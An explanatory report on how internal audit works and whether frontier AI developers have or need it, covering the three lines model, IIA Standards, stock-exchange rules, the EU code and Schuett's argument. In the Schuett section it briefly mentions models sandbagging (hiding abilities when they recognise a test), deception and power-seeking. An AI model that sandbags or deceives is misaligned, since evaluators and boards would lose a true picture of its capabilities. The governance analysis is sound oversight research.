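# Internal audit of AI model risks in technology companies

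## What internal audit is and what it would mean to audit an AI developer

Internal audit is the part of a company that checks whether the company has its risks under control. It does this for the board of directors, independently of the managers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Most internal auditors work on matters such as supplier payments, fraud and access to computer systems. A small number of companies now train AI models that could do serious harm far outside the company. Their boards have to judge whether the safeguards work, and internal audit is an obvious way for them to find out.

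Internal auditors provide assurance, which is an evidence-based statement, by someone not responsible for the work, that governance, risk management or controls are effective. A control is any measure meant to keep a risk within bounds, such as a required sign-off or a limit on who can copy a file. If the head of security tells the board that nobody can copy a trained model without permission, they are vouching for their own department. The board has assurance once an internal auditor has examined the access records, tested the procedure and reached the same view. Reasonable assurance rests on more evidence than limited assurance, and the auditor states it more firmly. Internal auditors also give advice, which does not count as assurance, for instance on the design of a new procedure.

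The internal audit function does this work, and its head is usually called the chief audit executive (CAE). The CAE normally reports to the board's audit committee, which oversees financial reporting, the external auditor and usually internal audit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that directors need this arrangement because those who are not executives work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. The CAE tells them how far they can trust what the chief risk officer reports to them about the size of the risks.

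Many writers on AI use "internal audit" more loosely, to mean any audit a company does itself. By that definition, researchers who review their own model for bias have done an internal audit. Schuett, like the audit profession, reserves the term for the independent function that answers to the board.

### What there is to audit at a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Schuett uses a UK government definition of frontier models as highly capable, general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. This standard changes over time, because models drop out of the category as better ones appear. Some policymakers have preferred a fixed standard. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic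 operations used in training.

Frontier model risk is the risk that a frontier model's capabilities, behaviour, misuse or theft causes serious harm. Gomez and colleagues list three technical areas that people commonly associate with catastrophic harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in harmful ways. Harm can occur before a model's public release, since a thief could steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or an employee could misuse an unreleased version. Banks use "model risk" much more narrowly, to mean the risk of losing money because a model, such as one that prices loans, is wrong or used wrongly.

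Developers have written rules for themselves about these dangers. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published statement of which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the versions Schuett reviewed, all three companies committed to pausing development and deployment if their safeguards were inadequate for what a model could do.

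Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached one of the thresholds. These evaluations test whether the model can do something that could enable severe harm. Testers might give a model realistic tasks to complete without human help, or see how much practical assistance it offers with a dangerous biological procedure. Gomez and colleagues report that by December 2025, developers had released models that crossed new thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had strengthened their deployment and security protections in response.

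The framework is the useful part for an auditor because it is a written commitment with named decisions, so the auditor can compare what the staff did with what the company promised.

### The three lines model

Internal auditors usually explain their place in a company with the three lines model. The first line runs the work, the second sets and monitors the rules, and the third, internal audit, checks both. The model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, which reports more than 265,000 members (*The Case for Integrated Assurance*, 2026). The IIA published an early version in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense". The current version, dated 8 July 2026, is one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, its official pronouncements on governance.

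The first line consists of the people who do the work and own its risks. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, writes that they design and operate both the processes and the controls. At an AI developer, they include the researchers who choose the data and train the model, the engineers who build products on it, and the executives above them. If the filter that should block requests for malware does not work, they are responsible, even if others should have noticed.

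A risk or safety-policy team belongs in the second line. Its members set the capability thresholds, specify which tests a model must go through before release, monitor whether the training and product teams comply, and argue with them when they do not. Compliance officers are usually in the second line too, and everyone in it still works for management.

Internal auditors are the third line. They check the training team's controls and the risk team's monitoring, and they report to the board. They do not train models, write the safety framework or vote on a release, because they would then be auditing their own decisions. External auditors and regulators are outside the three lines.

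Real jobs do not always fit neatly into one line, and for an auditor the label matters less than whether anyone is checking their own work. An "alignment" researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has a safety title, but is building the product and so does first-line work. Evaluators are harder to place. As Schuett points out, the people who develop a model often test it during training, while a separate team may test it again before deployment with prompts that the developers have not seen. The separate team looks much more like a second line. Information security staff may both run the defences and write the security policy. The 2026 revision did not settle where they belong, and according to a critique summarised in the GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the new definitions make such functions harder to assign.

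The separation is somewhat flexible. The IIA allows a CAE to take on second-line duties if safeguards protect the audit function's independence, and it reminds boards in its newsletter that an independent audit function need not be isolated. Auditors can share information about risks with the safety team without taking orders from it.

### The profession's rulebook

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) set the rules for internal audit. The IIA issued them on 9 January 2024 and, according to its page for the *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), they took effect on 9 January 2025. They contain 15 principles and 52 standards in five domains: the purpose of internal auditing, ethics and professionalism, the governance of the function, its management, and the performance of audits. Separate standards cover independence and competence, the two qualities most in doubt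 at an AI developer. Each standard lists requirements, which auditors "must" meet, then preferred practices, and ends with examples of evidence of conformance.

The Standards bind anyone who provides internal audit services, whether as employees or contractors, and make the CAE accountable for the whole function. They also list what the board and senior management must do, such as approving the charter and giving auditors unrestricted access to records and staff. The IIA calls these "essential conditions", but it has no power over a board that ignores them. If the board or senior management refuses one, the CAE must explain how the refusal will affect the audit work and discuss alternatives. A CAE who is not convinced by their reasons may conclude that the function cannot conform to the Standards, and should document that conclusion for the board and any outside assessor.

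The Standards also do not require a company to have internal audit, and the IIA acknowledges that not every organisation has to have it.

The main consequence of not meeting the Standards is disclosure. The CAE must document which requirement the auditors could not meet, why, what they did instead and with what effect. If the failure affects one audit, the report on that audit must disclose it. If it affects the scope or operation of the whole function, the CAE must tell the board and senior management. The CAE also reports the results of an internal quality review every year, and at least once every five years a qualified outsider must assess the function or validate its self-assessment. A function may state that an audit conformed with the Standards only if the results of its supervision and quality programme support the statement.

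This regime is mild compared with aviation or banking supervision. Some laws prescribe what an internal audit function must do, and failing to comply can have legal consequences. Otherwise, the pressure on a weak audit function comes from the company's own board, which will apply little if it does not care about audit.

### One audit from start to finish

An audit has the same stages whether it covers payroll or the release of an AI model. The following example uses a fictional developer to illustrate them.

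The CAE assesses the risks to the company's objectives at least once a year, with input from the board and senior management. One common method is to list everything that auditors could examine, the "audit universe", and rank the entries by risk. This developer's list includes payroll, cloud spending, the security of model weights and the approval of model releases. The CAE uses the ranking to draw up an audit plan, which the board must approve. The CAE must give the board a reason for leaving out any high-risk area, such as model releases. The IIA suggests that fast-changing organisations may need to update the plan every quarter or even every month.

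The board approves an audit of release approvals. The auditors meet the managers concerned, learn how the process is supposed to run, and decide where it could go wrong. They set the scope, here every release in the past twelve months, and settle the criteria for judging what they find. The rules in the developer's own safety framework are the obvious criteria, but if the auditors judge them inadequate, they must work out better ones with the board or senior management.

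Fieldwork is the gathering and testing of evidence. The auditors interview the release managers, ask an engineer to walk them through a release, and take the approval records straight from the release software, since evidence that an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than a manager's summary. The year had only eight releases, so they examine all of them. They test the controls for design effectiveness (whether a control would work if people followed it) and operating effectiveness (whether people did follow it and it worked). If a manager withholds records, the auditors first try to resolve the matter with management. The CAE must take it to the board if that fails, and the final report has to explain the gap.

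A finding is a gap between the criteria and what the auditors discovered. The auditors found one in this case, and they write it up in five parts.

| Part of the finding | What it records | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What should happen | The head of safety must approve every release in writing, after reading the dangerous-capability results and before outside users get access. |
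| Condition | What did happen | Seven of the eight releases had approval in time. A coding model went live on a Thursday, and its approval is dated the following Monday. |
| Cause | Why it happened | The release software demands approval only for a "new model". The product team had labelled this one an "update", and no rule defines the difference. |
| Consequence | What harm did or could follow | For four days the public could use a model whose test results the head of safety had not read. A more dangerous model could get out the same way. |
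| Recommendation | What would fix it | Make the software block any release without approval, whatever its label. |

The finding is that when the company released the coding model, it did not know the model's test results, or at least the person responsible for knowing them did not. The results may have been excellent, and the finding does not imply that the model was dangerous.

The cause takes the most work to identify. The IIA advises auditors to keep asking why, together with the managers, who may understand the process better than the auditors do. Here, asking why leads them to a flaw in the software's design. If they had stopped at "somebody forgot", the remedy would have been a reminder email, which would not have fixed the flaw.

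The auditors rate the finding by the likelihood and impact of the risk and discuss the finding with the managers. Their final report gives the audit's objectives and scope, the findings in order of importance, and an overall conclusion on whether the controls are effective. It must also list who is responsible for each correction and when they plan to finish. If auditors and managers still disagree, each side can attach a statement.

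The auditors then track the promised correction and, for a serious finding, test it again, in this case perhaps by trying to push a dummy update through the software without approval. If the date passes and nothing has changed, the CAE has to decide whether management, by doing nothing, has accepted more risk than the company's stated tolerance allows. If so, the CAE raises the matter with senior management and, if that doesn't resolve it, with the board. The CAE's duty ends there. Under the Standards, the board decides how to address the problem with management, and the CAE's role does not include stopping a release.

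### Checks that are not internal audit

Several other kinds of check go on at technology companies, and some of them also go by the name of audit.

The best-known type of audit is the external financial audit. An accounting firm such as KPMG or EY examines whether a company has prepared its financial statements according to a recognised accounting standard, and gives an opinion that investors can rely on. Because that opinion is about the accounts, an AI developer could receive a clean one even if its staff had ignored its safety framework all year.

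In red-teaming, people attack a model or computer system to find its weaknesses, for example by trying to talk a chatbot into giving instructions it should refuse to give. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the system is secure, because a more skilful attacker might have succeeded. An internal auditor would want to know how long the red team had, what it was not allowed to try, and whether anyone fixed the weaknesses it found.

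Model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, and dangerous-capability evaluations are one type. Schuett counts the research organisation METR as an auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned it to test their models, but notes that METR does not see itself as one. METR tested the models themselves, whereas internal auditors examine the company's arrangements, including those for evaluations. They check who chose the tests, whether the people running them wanted the model to pass, and whether the results reached the person who approves the release in time to affect the decision.

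Compliance monitoring is the function most similar to internal audit, and people often confuse the two. Compliance staff check continually whether colleagues follow the rules. At the invented developer, a compliance officer reviewing the week's releases might have caught the late approval within days, whereas the auditors caught it months later. But compliance officers are part of management, and their reports may go no higher than the executive who wanted the release. The auditors report to the board, and they would also examine why the compliance officer missed the late approval.

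Internal auditors can use the results of all these checks, and the IIA requires the CAE to coordinate with whoever does them and to consider relying on their work. A CAE who relies on another party's work must document why it deserves trust, considering the party's competence, methods and any conflict of interest, and remains responsible for the conclusion. For example, if a CAE tells the board that a model's safeguards are sound because an outside laboratory tested them, the CAE is still responsible for that conclusion if the laboratory made a mistake.

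## Which technology companies have internal audit, and whether it covers AI models

No general US law requires a technology company to have an internal audit function. Where a requirement exists, it usually comes from the stock exchange that lists the company's shares. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires listed companies to have one, but Nasdaq does not. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic have all listed on Nasdaq, so if they have internal auditors, it is not because the exchange requires it.

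### What the stock exchanges require

*IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026) reproduces the NYSE's account of its rule that every listed company must have an internal audit function. This function gives managers and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. The company may hire an outside firm to do this, but not the firm that audits its accounts. An auditor could take "risk management" to include the decision to release a dangerous model. But the rule does not specify any particular risks, so a company whose auditors reviewed only expense claims and supplier contracts could probably still say that it complied.

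The NYSE's internal audit requirement also applies to "controlled" companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The NYSE exempts these companies from three other requirements, which concern independent directors and the committees for nominations and pay.

In 2013 the New York Stock Exchange still expected a company to have internal auditors on the day it listed. It now allows a year, and on 31 July 2026 it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, for permission to allow five. It argues that newly listed companies are already busy replacing accounting systems and hiring finance staff, and that new directors need time to learn the business before they can design a useful audit function. Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026) gives the SEC's deadline as 45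 days from official publication, extendable to 90.

Internal auditors opposed the NYSE proposal. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) asked for more than the three weeks allowed for comment in its *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026), and later urged the SEC to reject the proposal, according to *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026). CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* reports more than 100 comment letters. Auditors have an interest in companies being required to hire them, but five years is a long time in AI. Under the proposed rule, a developer that had listed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would not yet need an internal auditor.

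In February 2013 Nasdaq proposed requiring every listed company to establish and maintain an internal audit function, in terms much like the NYSE's rule. It withdrew the proposal within months, according to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2013). Nasdaq said it did so because of the breadth and nature of the comments from listed companies and others, and told companies it intended to revise and resubmit the rule. In 2026 the NYSE could still cite Nasdaq's lack of such a requirement as a reason to relax its own.

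### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act adds

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, applies to companies listed on either exchange. It requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the company's reports to investors. Managers must assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the external auditor must also attest to those controls. The rule that a listed company's audit committee must consist of independent directors also comes from the Act.

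The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not require companies to have internal audit. EY's sample audit committee charter draws on the Act and on NYSE and Nasdaq rules, but EY has to assume that the company has an internal audit function, and adds a note that Nasdaq does not require one. The Act does bar a company's external auditor from also doing its internal audit.

Many companies hire internal auditors because of Sarbanes-Oxley, since somebody has to test the financial controls that managers vouch for each year. The Act gives companies very little reason to have them examine AI models. Its closest connection to the models is through "disclosure controls", the procedures that bring the information needed for SEC filings to the executives who sign them. This information need not be financial. If a listed developer tells investors how it tests its models, its executives need some way of knowing that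 the description is true, and internal auditors could check it for them. Checking the description is a much smaller job than checking whether the tests were any good.

According to Dunshee, the NYSE defends its five-year proposal by arguing that internal audit supplements the protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so investors can safely wait longer for it. This argument is reasonable for financial accounts but not for frontier model risk. The Act does not require anyone to test a model's safeguards, so internal audit has no protections to supplement there.

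### Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure the company calls "novel". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic considers itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and said so again in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), by which time Nasdaq had approved the listing.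 Nasdaq doesn't require controlled companies to have a majority of independent directors, but they must still have an independent audit committee.

So Anthropic must have a committee that a chief audit executive could report to, but it doesn't have to appoint one. If it had chosen to list on the NYSE, it would have needed an internal audit function by November 2027, or by November 2031 under the proposed rule.

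None of this shows whether Anthropic has internal auditors. Companies often hire them before or soon after going public, because managers normally have to include their first assessment of financial controls in the company's second annual report. A team hired to meet that deadline would probably spend its first year or two on revenue and computing contracts, and might not review the AI models until later.

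Anthropic's structure would also affect what happened to a bad audit report. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. Five of the seven directors at that point were not Anthropic executives, which is enough for an audit committee that can hear from an auditor without the founders present. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can, together with the employees, overrule the trust. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, and the same question is worth asking about an audit finding.

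An internal auditor's authority comes from the board, and OpenAI's board had little when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

Stock exchange rules do not apply to OpenAI while its shares are unlisted, and most of Sarbanes-Oxley covers only companies that report to the SEC. A private company can have no internal audit function, or have an excellent one without disclosing it. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. It must now comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, but it has a deadline for setting up internal audit only if it is listed on the NYSE. Any internal auditors it has must weigh xAI's models against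 its rockets and satellite network when deciding what to audit.

### The large listed companies

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all have internal audit functions, even though Nasdaq does not require them. It is harder to find out what the auditors examine, because companies publish their audit committees' charters but not their audit plans or reports.

Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* begins with the committee's oversight of accounting and financial reporting, including internal controls, followed by the relationship with the external auditors and matters such as tax planning, treasury policy and currency exposure. These are the committee's priorities, but an audit plan can go well beyond them. In 2024 a group of shareholders proposed adding AI oversight to the charter, and the proposal failed. It would have made the directors' responsibility clearer, though a charter that mentions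 AI does not commit the internal auditors to examining a particular model.

Microsoft has been more explicit. Its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, the company's frontier safety framework, is subject to its wider corporate governance, which Microsoft says includes independent internal audit. The internal auditors therefore have a clear mandate to examine whether staff follow the framework, though this does not show that they have done such an audit. On Microsoft's board, the committee for environmental, social and public policy matters deals with responsible AI, while internal audit answers to the audit committee, so a finding about a model would have to reach both committees.

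Meta's equivalent is called the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee. "Risk" could include AI, but the title is weak evidence of how closely the committee examines AI models. At Meta and Amazon, as at most companies, a committee's responsibility for "risk" can mean anything from reviewing model releases in detail to looking at one slide a year.

It is unclear what internal audit covers at these four companies, and at a newer developer it may be unclear whether the function exists at all. A company's silence is poor evidence on either point, because internal audit reports are confidential in every industry. A company that had audited its model releases thoroughly could look the same from outside as one that had never considered it. A job advertisement for an AI auditor would be slightly better evidence, since it shows an intention to hire. A dated description of an actual audit would settle the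 matter if it included the scope, the criteria and the committee that received the report.

### Whether the developers' own safety bodies count

The leading developers have internal bodies that review the safety of their models. Such a body counts as internal audit, or the third line, only if it answers to the board and stays out of the decisions it reviews. The table shows whether these bodies met both conditions, according to the companies' own policies in 2025.

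| Body | Whom it reports to | Its part in decisions | Whether its reports reach the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Management | Approves deployment, with the chief executive | Yes, and they reach the trust |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Management | Recommends which safeguards are sufficient | Indirectly, through a board committee that oversees the process |
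| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | It is a committee of the board | Can delay or halt a release | It is part of the board |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Management | Review and approve plans for models that reach a warning threshold | The framework does not describe a route |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of implementing its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, took the post in 2024. The reporting is quite good, because the trust receives the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company releases it. But those reports come from people who want to release the model, or have at least agreed to. If the officer has misjudged the evidence, the reports to the board will contain the same mistake, however clear and well organised they are.

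Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team is a better candidate for internal audit. It looks for flaws in the company's own safety arguments, and in 2025 it published a critical review of a risk report by colleagues. (METR reviewed the same report from outside.) The team does not approve releases, but it belongs to the research organisation, where a manager could in principle move its staff to other work. An internal audit function is protected from that because the board approves its plan and budget.

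OpenAI's leadership appoints senior staff to the company's Safety Advisory Group. The group examines the evidence about a model and recommends safeguards, and leadership decides whether to accept the recommendation. This is second-line work, and a company needs people who know its models well enough to debate a release before it is decided. But these people cannot later give the board an independent opinion on the quality of that debate, because they took part in it.

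In the three lines model, the Safety and Security Committee corresponds to an audit committee, a body to which internal auditors could report. It can easily be mistaken for the third line, internal audit itself, because it is independent of management and has real power. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and Altman is not a member. Its members have other jobs, and without auditors they learn about the company's safeguards mainly from the people who built them. In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have an AI safety committee on the board, which would have the same problem. Either committee would be more useful with an internal audit function reporting to it.

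At Google DeepMind, two councils of senior staff, the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. A council at Google may also take part. If these councils audited this process, they too would be reviewing their own decisions. The company keeps some of its testers separate from the teams that build the models. Its parent, Alphabet, certainly has an internal audit function, which is not certain for the other two developers. Alphabet's auditors could examine the councils without creating a new institution.

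A developer with all of these bodies would have a strong second line and an informed board committee, but no third line to check independently whether the second line was doing its job.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer than any stock exchange's rules to including that check. The Code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8, and Meta refused to sign.

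Commitment 8 deals with who is responsible for "systemic risk", the Code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories must assign four responsibilities:

- oversight of how the company assesses and reduces these risks, which goes to a board committee or another independent body;
- ownership of the risks, which goes to the executives who run research and products and to their staff;
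- support and monitoring, which goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer;
- assurance to the board, or to a similar independent body, that the company's processes and safeguards are adequate.

This is the three lines model with the board above it. The Code's examples of a suitable person to be responsible for assurance include a chief audit executive and a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent" and, where appropriate, outside assurance. A signatory that assigns these responsibilities, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled this part of the commitment. Smaller companies can have the board itself review the arrangements periodically.

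An internal audit function would therefore satisfy the assurance part of Commitment 8 if it assessed whether the company handles systemic risk adequately. The auditors would have to reach a conclusion on matters such as whether the dangerous-capability evaluations were strong enough to support a release. A function that covers only financial controls does not provide this assurance, even if it has a good charter and a senior head.

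The Code does not require internal audit. It lists internal assurance providers "if available" among those who may hold responsibility, and it also allows a relevant sub-committee to be the responsible party. A company might nominate its safety review group, but a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would fit the role poorly because its work belongs under support and monitoring. The Code also bars the executive in charge of monitoring from being responsible for core business that may create the risk, such as research. Anthropic's decision to give the scaling post to its chief science officer seems hard to reconcile with this rule, unless another executive does the monitoring for the purposes of the Code.

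The safety framework that signatories give to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the largest models, must describe how they have allocated these responsibilities. The public gets at most a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026, so it can ask a developer who provides its assurance and what they have examined. It may already know which of these companies have internal auditors working on AI models, but investors and the public don't have that information.

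## The argument that frontier developers need internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has made the fullest case for internal audit at AI developers. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, addressed companies that want to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. He revised the paper in 2024 and gave it a new title, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. His argument comes down to four premises:

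1. Frontier developers' risk management practices have gaps.
2. Their boards have no independent way of learning about the gaps.
3. An internal audit function would find some of the gaps and tell the board.
4. The benefits would exceed the costs.

If all four are true, developers should set up internal audit functions. The argument also depends on the board acting on what it learns, which Schuett mostly takes for granted.

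### What Schuett expects auditors to find

Schuett's main example is dangerous-capability evaluations, which he thinks can mislead a developer. The developer may not have tested for the capability that matters. Laboratory results may not reliably predict what a model does in the real world. Researchers who test their own model usually want to release it, so they may unconsciously play down a worrying result. Most tests also record only how a model behaves, so they would fail if a model learned to recognise a test and hide its abilities ("sandbagging").

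Auditors could look for each of these problems. Schuett suggests that they compare the developer's list of tests with those of other companies, check how well early results predict later ones, and sit in on discussions of the results to challenge convenient interpretations. Auditors with enough technical skill could test a model for deception themselves. He also suggests that they hire outside attackers to test the company's security, and check whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only complete its required steps. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

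He also suggests that internal auditors could serve as a contact for whistleblowers, a less traditional role. Suppose an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who delays the release. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not report to the research lead. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer could tell them things that would be dangerous to make public.

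In 2023, Schuett listed five limitations of internal audit: it adds friction, there is little evidence for its benefits, it depends on the people who do it, it costs money, and it is no "silver bullet". The 2024 version keeps the friction and the dependence on individuals, omits the other three, and adds the risk that senior management will capture the function. He still calls internal audit an "obvious first step" that might not be sufficient.

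### Whether developers' practices have gaps

Schuett (2024) concluded from public information that developers mostly did not follow established practice in risk governance. A more systematic survey, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

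The scores for internal audit were especially low. Seven of the twelve companies got 0%, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft got the highest score, 50%, because its framework mentions internal audit. Stelling and colleagues did not score it higher because Microsoft had not made clear whether the auditors would examine the risks and controls or only check that staff had followed procedure.

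These scores assess only the companies' written frameworks. Meta and Amazon both have internal audit functions, but scored zero because their frameworks do not give those functions a role. A company could also do more or less in private than it promises in public. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

Their results suggest which gaps an auditor could help with. On governance, a hypothetical company that combined every developer's best practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so good practices exist but most developers have not adopted them. On analysing and evaluating risk, even the hypothetical company would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to do it well. An auditor can usefully tell the board that the company has no reliable way to measure a certain danger, but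 cannot do the research needed to develop one.

### Whether boards lack an independent view

Schuett cites the firing of Sam Altman at OpenAI as a cautionary example. The directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them and even lied. Schuett advises treating these reports with caution and admits that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. Even without an auditor, the directors seem to have distrusted what they were hearing, but an auditor might have given them evidence to show employees and investors.

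Boards have some independent information about the models. Gomez and colleagues describe tests by the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research (which looks for scheming and deception) and Irregular (which measures models' skill at cyberattacks). Developers also obtain standard security certificates. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provides assurance about a developer's governance, its organisational controls or its compliance with its own safety framework.

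Anthropic is a partial exception. It committed to having an outside party review its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy about once a year. The policy limited the review to whether staff followed the procedures and did not require the reviewer to assess whether the procedures worked. The premise is therefore too strong, because boards get some independent evidence about what the models can do, though very little about how well the company manages them.

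### Whether internal audit finds problems and prevents harm

No one has studied the effect of internal audit at an AI developer. In 2023 Schuett wrote that the benefits were "somewhat speculative" and that findings from other industries might not apply. He left this caveat out of the 2024 list, although there was still no such study.

The most relevant research on misconduct is a doctoral dissertation, *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege 2013). It used confidential IIA survey data with 1,398 observations of 617 US companies between 2000 and 2009. Ege scored each internal audit function on its size, its reporting relationship with the audit committee, the experience, certification and training of its staff, and whether the company used it to train future managers. He then checked government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits for credible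 allegations that the companies' executives had deliberately broken the law, for example through fraud or bribery.

Companies with better internal audit had less misconduct, even after Ege adjusted for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. The overall rate of misconduct was 9.9%. A company whose internal audit quality was one standard deviation above average (better than about five in six companies, if the scores follow a bell curve) was 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct, a reduction of about a quarter. Ege's full dissertation also calculates the effect for a company that is average in every other respect. Its risk is 1.6%, and better internal audit lowers it by 0.5 points, or about 30%.

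This is a large effect, but it may not be entirely due to the auditors. Honest executives may be more willing to pay for good auditors, and Ege could not measure honesty. He found that after misconduct came to light, companies hired more experienced and better certified auditors than similar companies did. Their boards may have believed that this would prevent further misconduct, or they may have just wanted to appear to be acting. After the drug company Amgen illegally marketed two drugs, the government insisted that its agreement with a federal inspector general include an internal audit programme for compliance with healthcare rules.

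*Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to measuring what an audit changes. It compared audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company, so differences between companies could not explain the result. Managers of the audited units reported a greater fall in risk and a greater improvement in performance. The weakness is that the study measured perceived risk, and a manager who has just spent weeks with the auditors may well feel safer even if the risk has not fallen.

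Other results are mixed. *Determinants and consequences of internal audit functions within colleges and universities* found that US institutions with internal audit had fewer reported material weaknesses (serious flaws in their controls) in their major programmes, but a low count could also mean that nobody looked hard. Johl and colleagues (2013), in *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, studied Malaysian companies and at first found, contrary to their expectations, that better internal audit went with larger "abnormal accruals", accounting adjustments that can be a sign of manipulated profits. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, describe the earlier evidence as weaker than intuition would suggest. They argue that competence and independence work only in combination, so a study that adds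 them up can miss the effect.

Ege examined competence and objectivity separately and found that competent internal audit functions were associated with less misconduct, but objective ones were not. This is awkward for anyone who focuses mainly on reporting lines. It does not show that objectivity is useless, since he measured it from survey answers, and a reporting line on paper may reveal little about whether an auditor dares to criticise the chief executive. But the result counts against hiring a well-connected team of financial auditors and expecting them to understand model evaluations.

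How much of this applies to AI depends on the type of failure. Executives who pay bribes know they are breaking the law, and they may stop if they think an auditor will notice. Fear of auditors might also discourage staff from skipping a required test or releasing a model without approval. It would not help when a team wrongly believes its tests are good. Auditors could correct that mistake only if they understood the tests better than the team did, or found someone who did.

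The accounting studies also count events that are common enough to analyze statistically. If internal audit cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a quarter, no study of a handful of developers could detect the change. Evidence from other industries therefore moderately supports the idea that auditors would make developers follow their own rules, but gives almost no support to the idea that auditors would discover when those rules are wrong.

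### Whether it is worth the cost and the delay

Schuett suggests that most developers start with a chief audit executive and two full-time staff, and grow to between three and five staff over two years. Small teams are common. An IIA advocacy sheet, *Internal Audit Is an Affordable, High-Value Investor Protection*, reports that 36% of US listed companies outside finance have fewer than ten internal auditors. The salaries would be a negligible expense for a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars.

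He expects the benefits to exceed the costs "in most cases", partly because companies can get some of the value cheaply, such as by asking one or two employees to review risk management part-time. This is the weakest step in his argument, because part-time reviewers with other jobs at the company would lack the independence that makes internal audit attractive. He therefore cannot credit the cheap version with the benefits of the full one.

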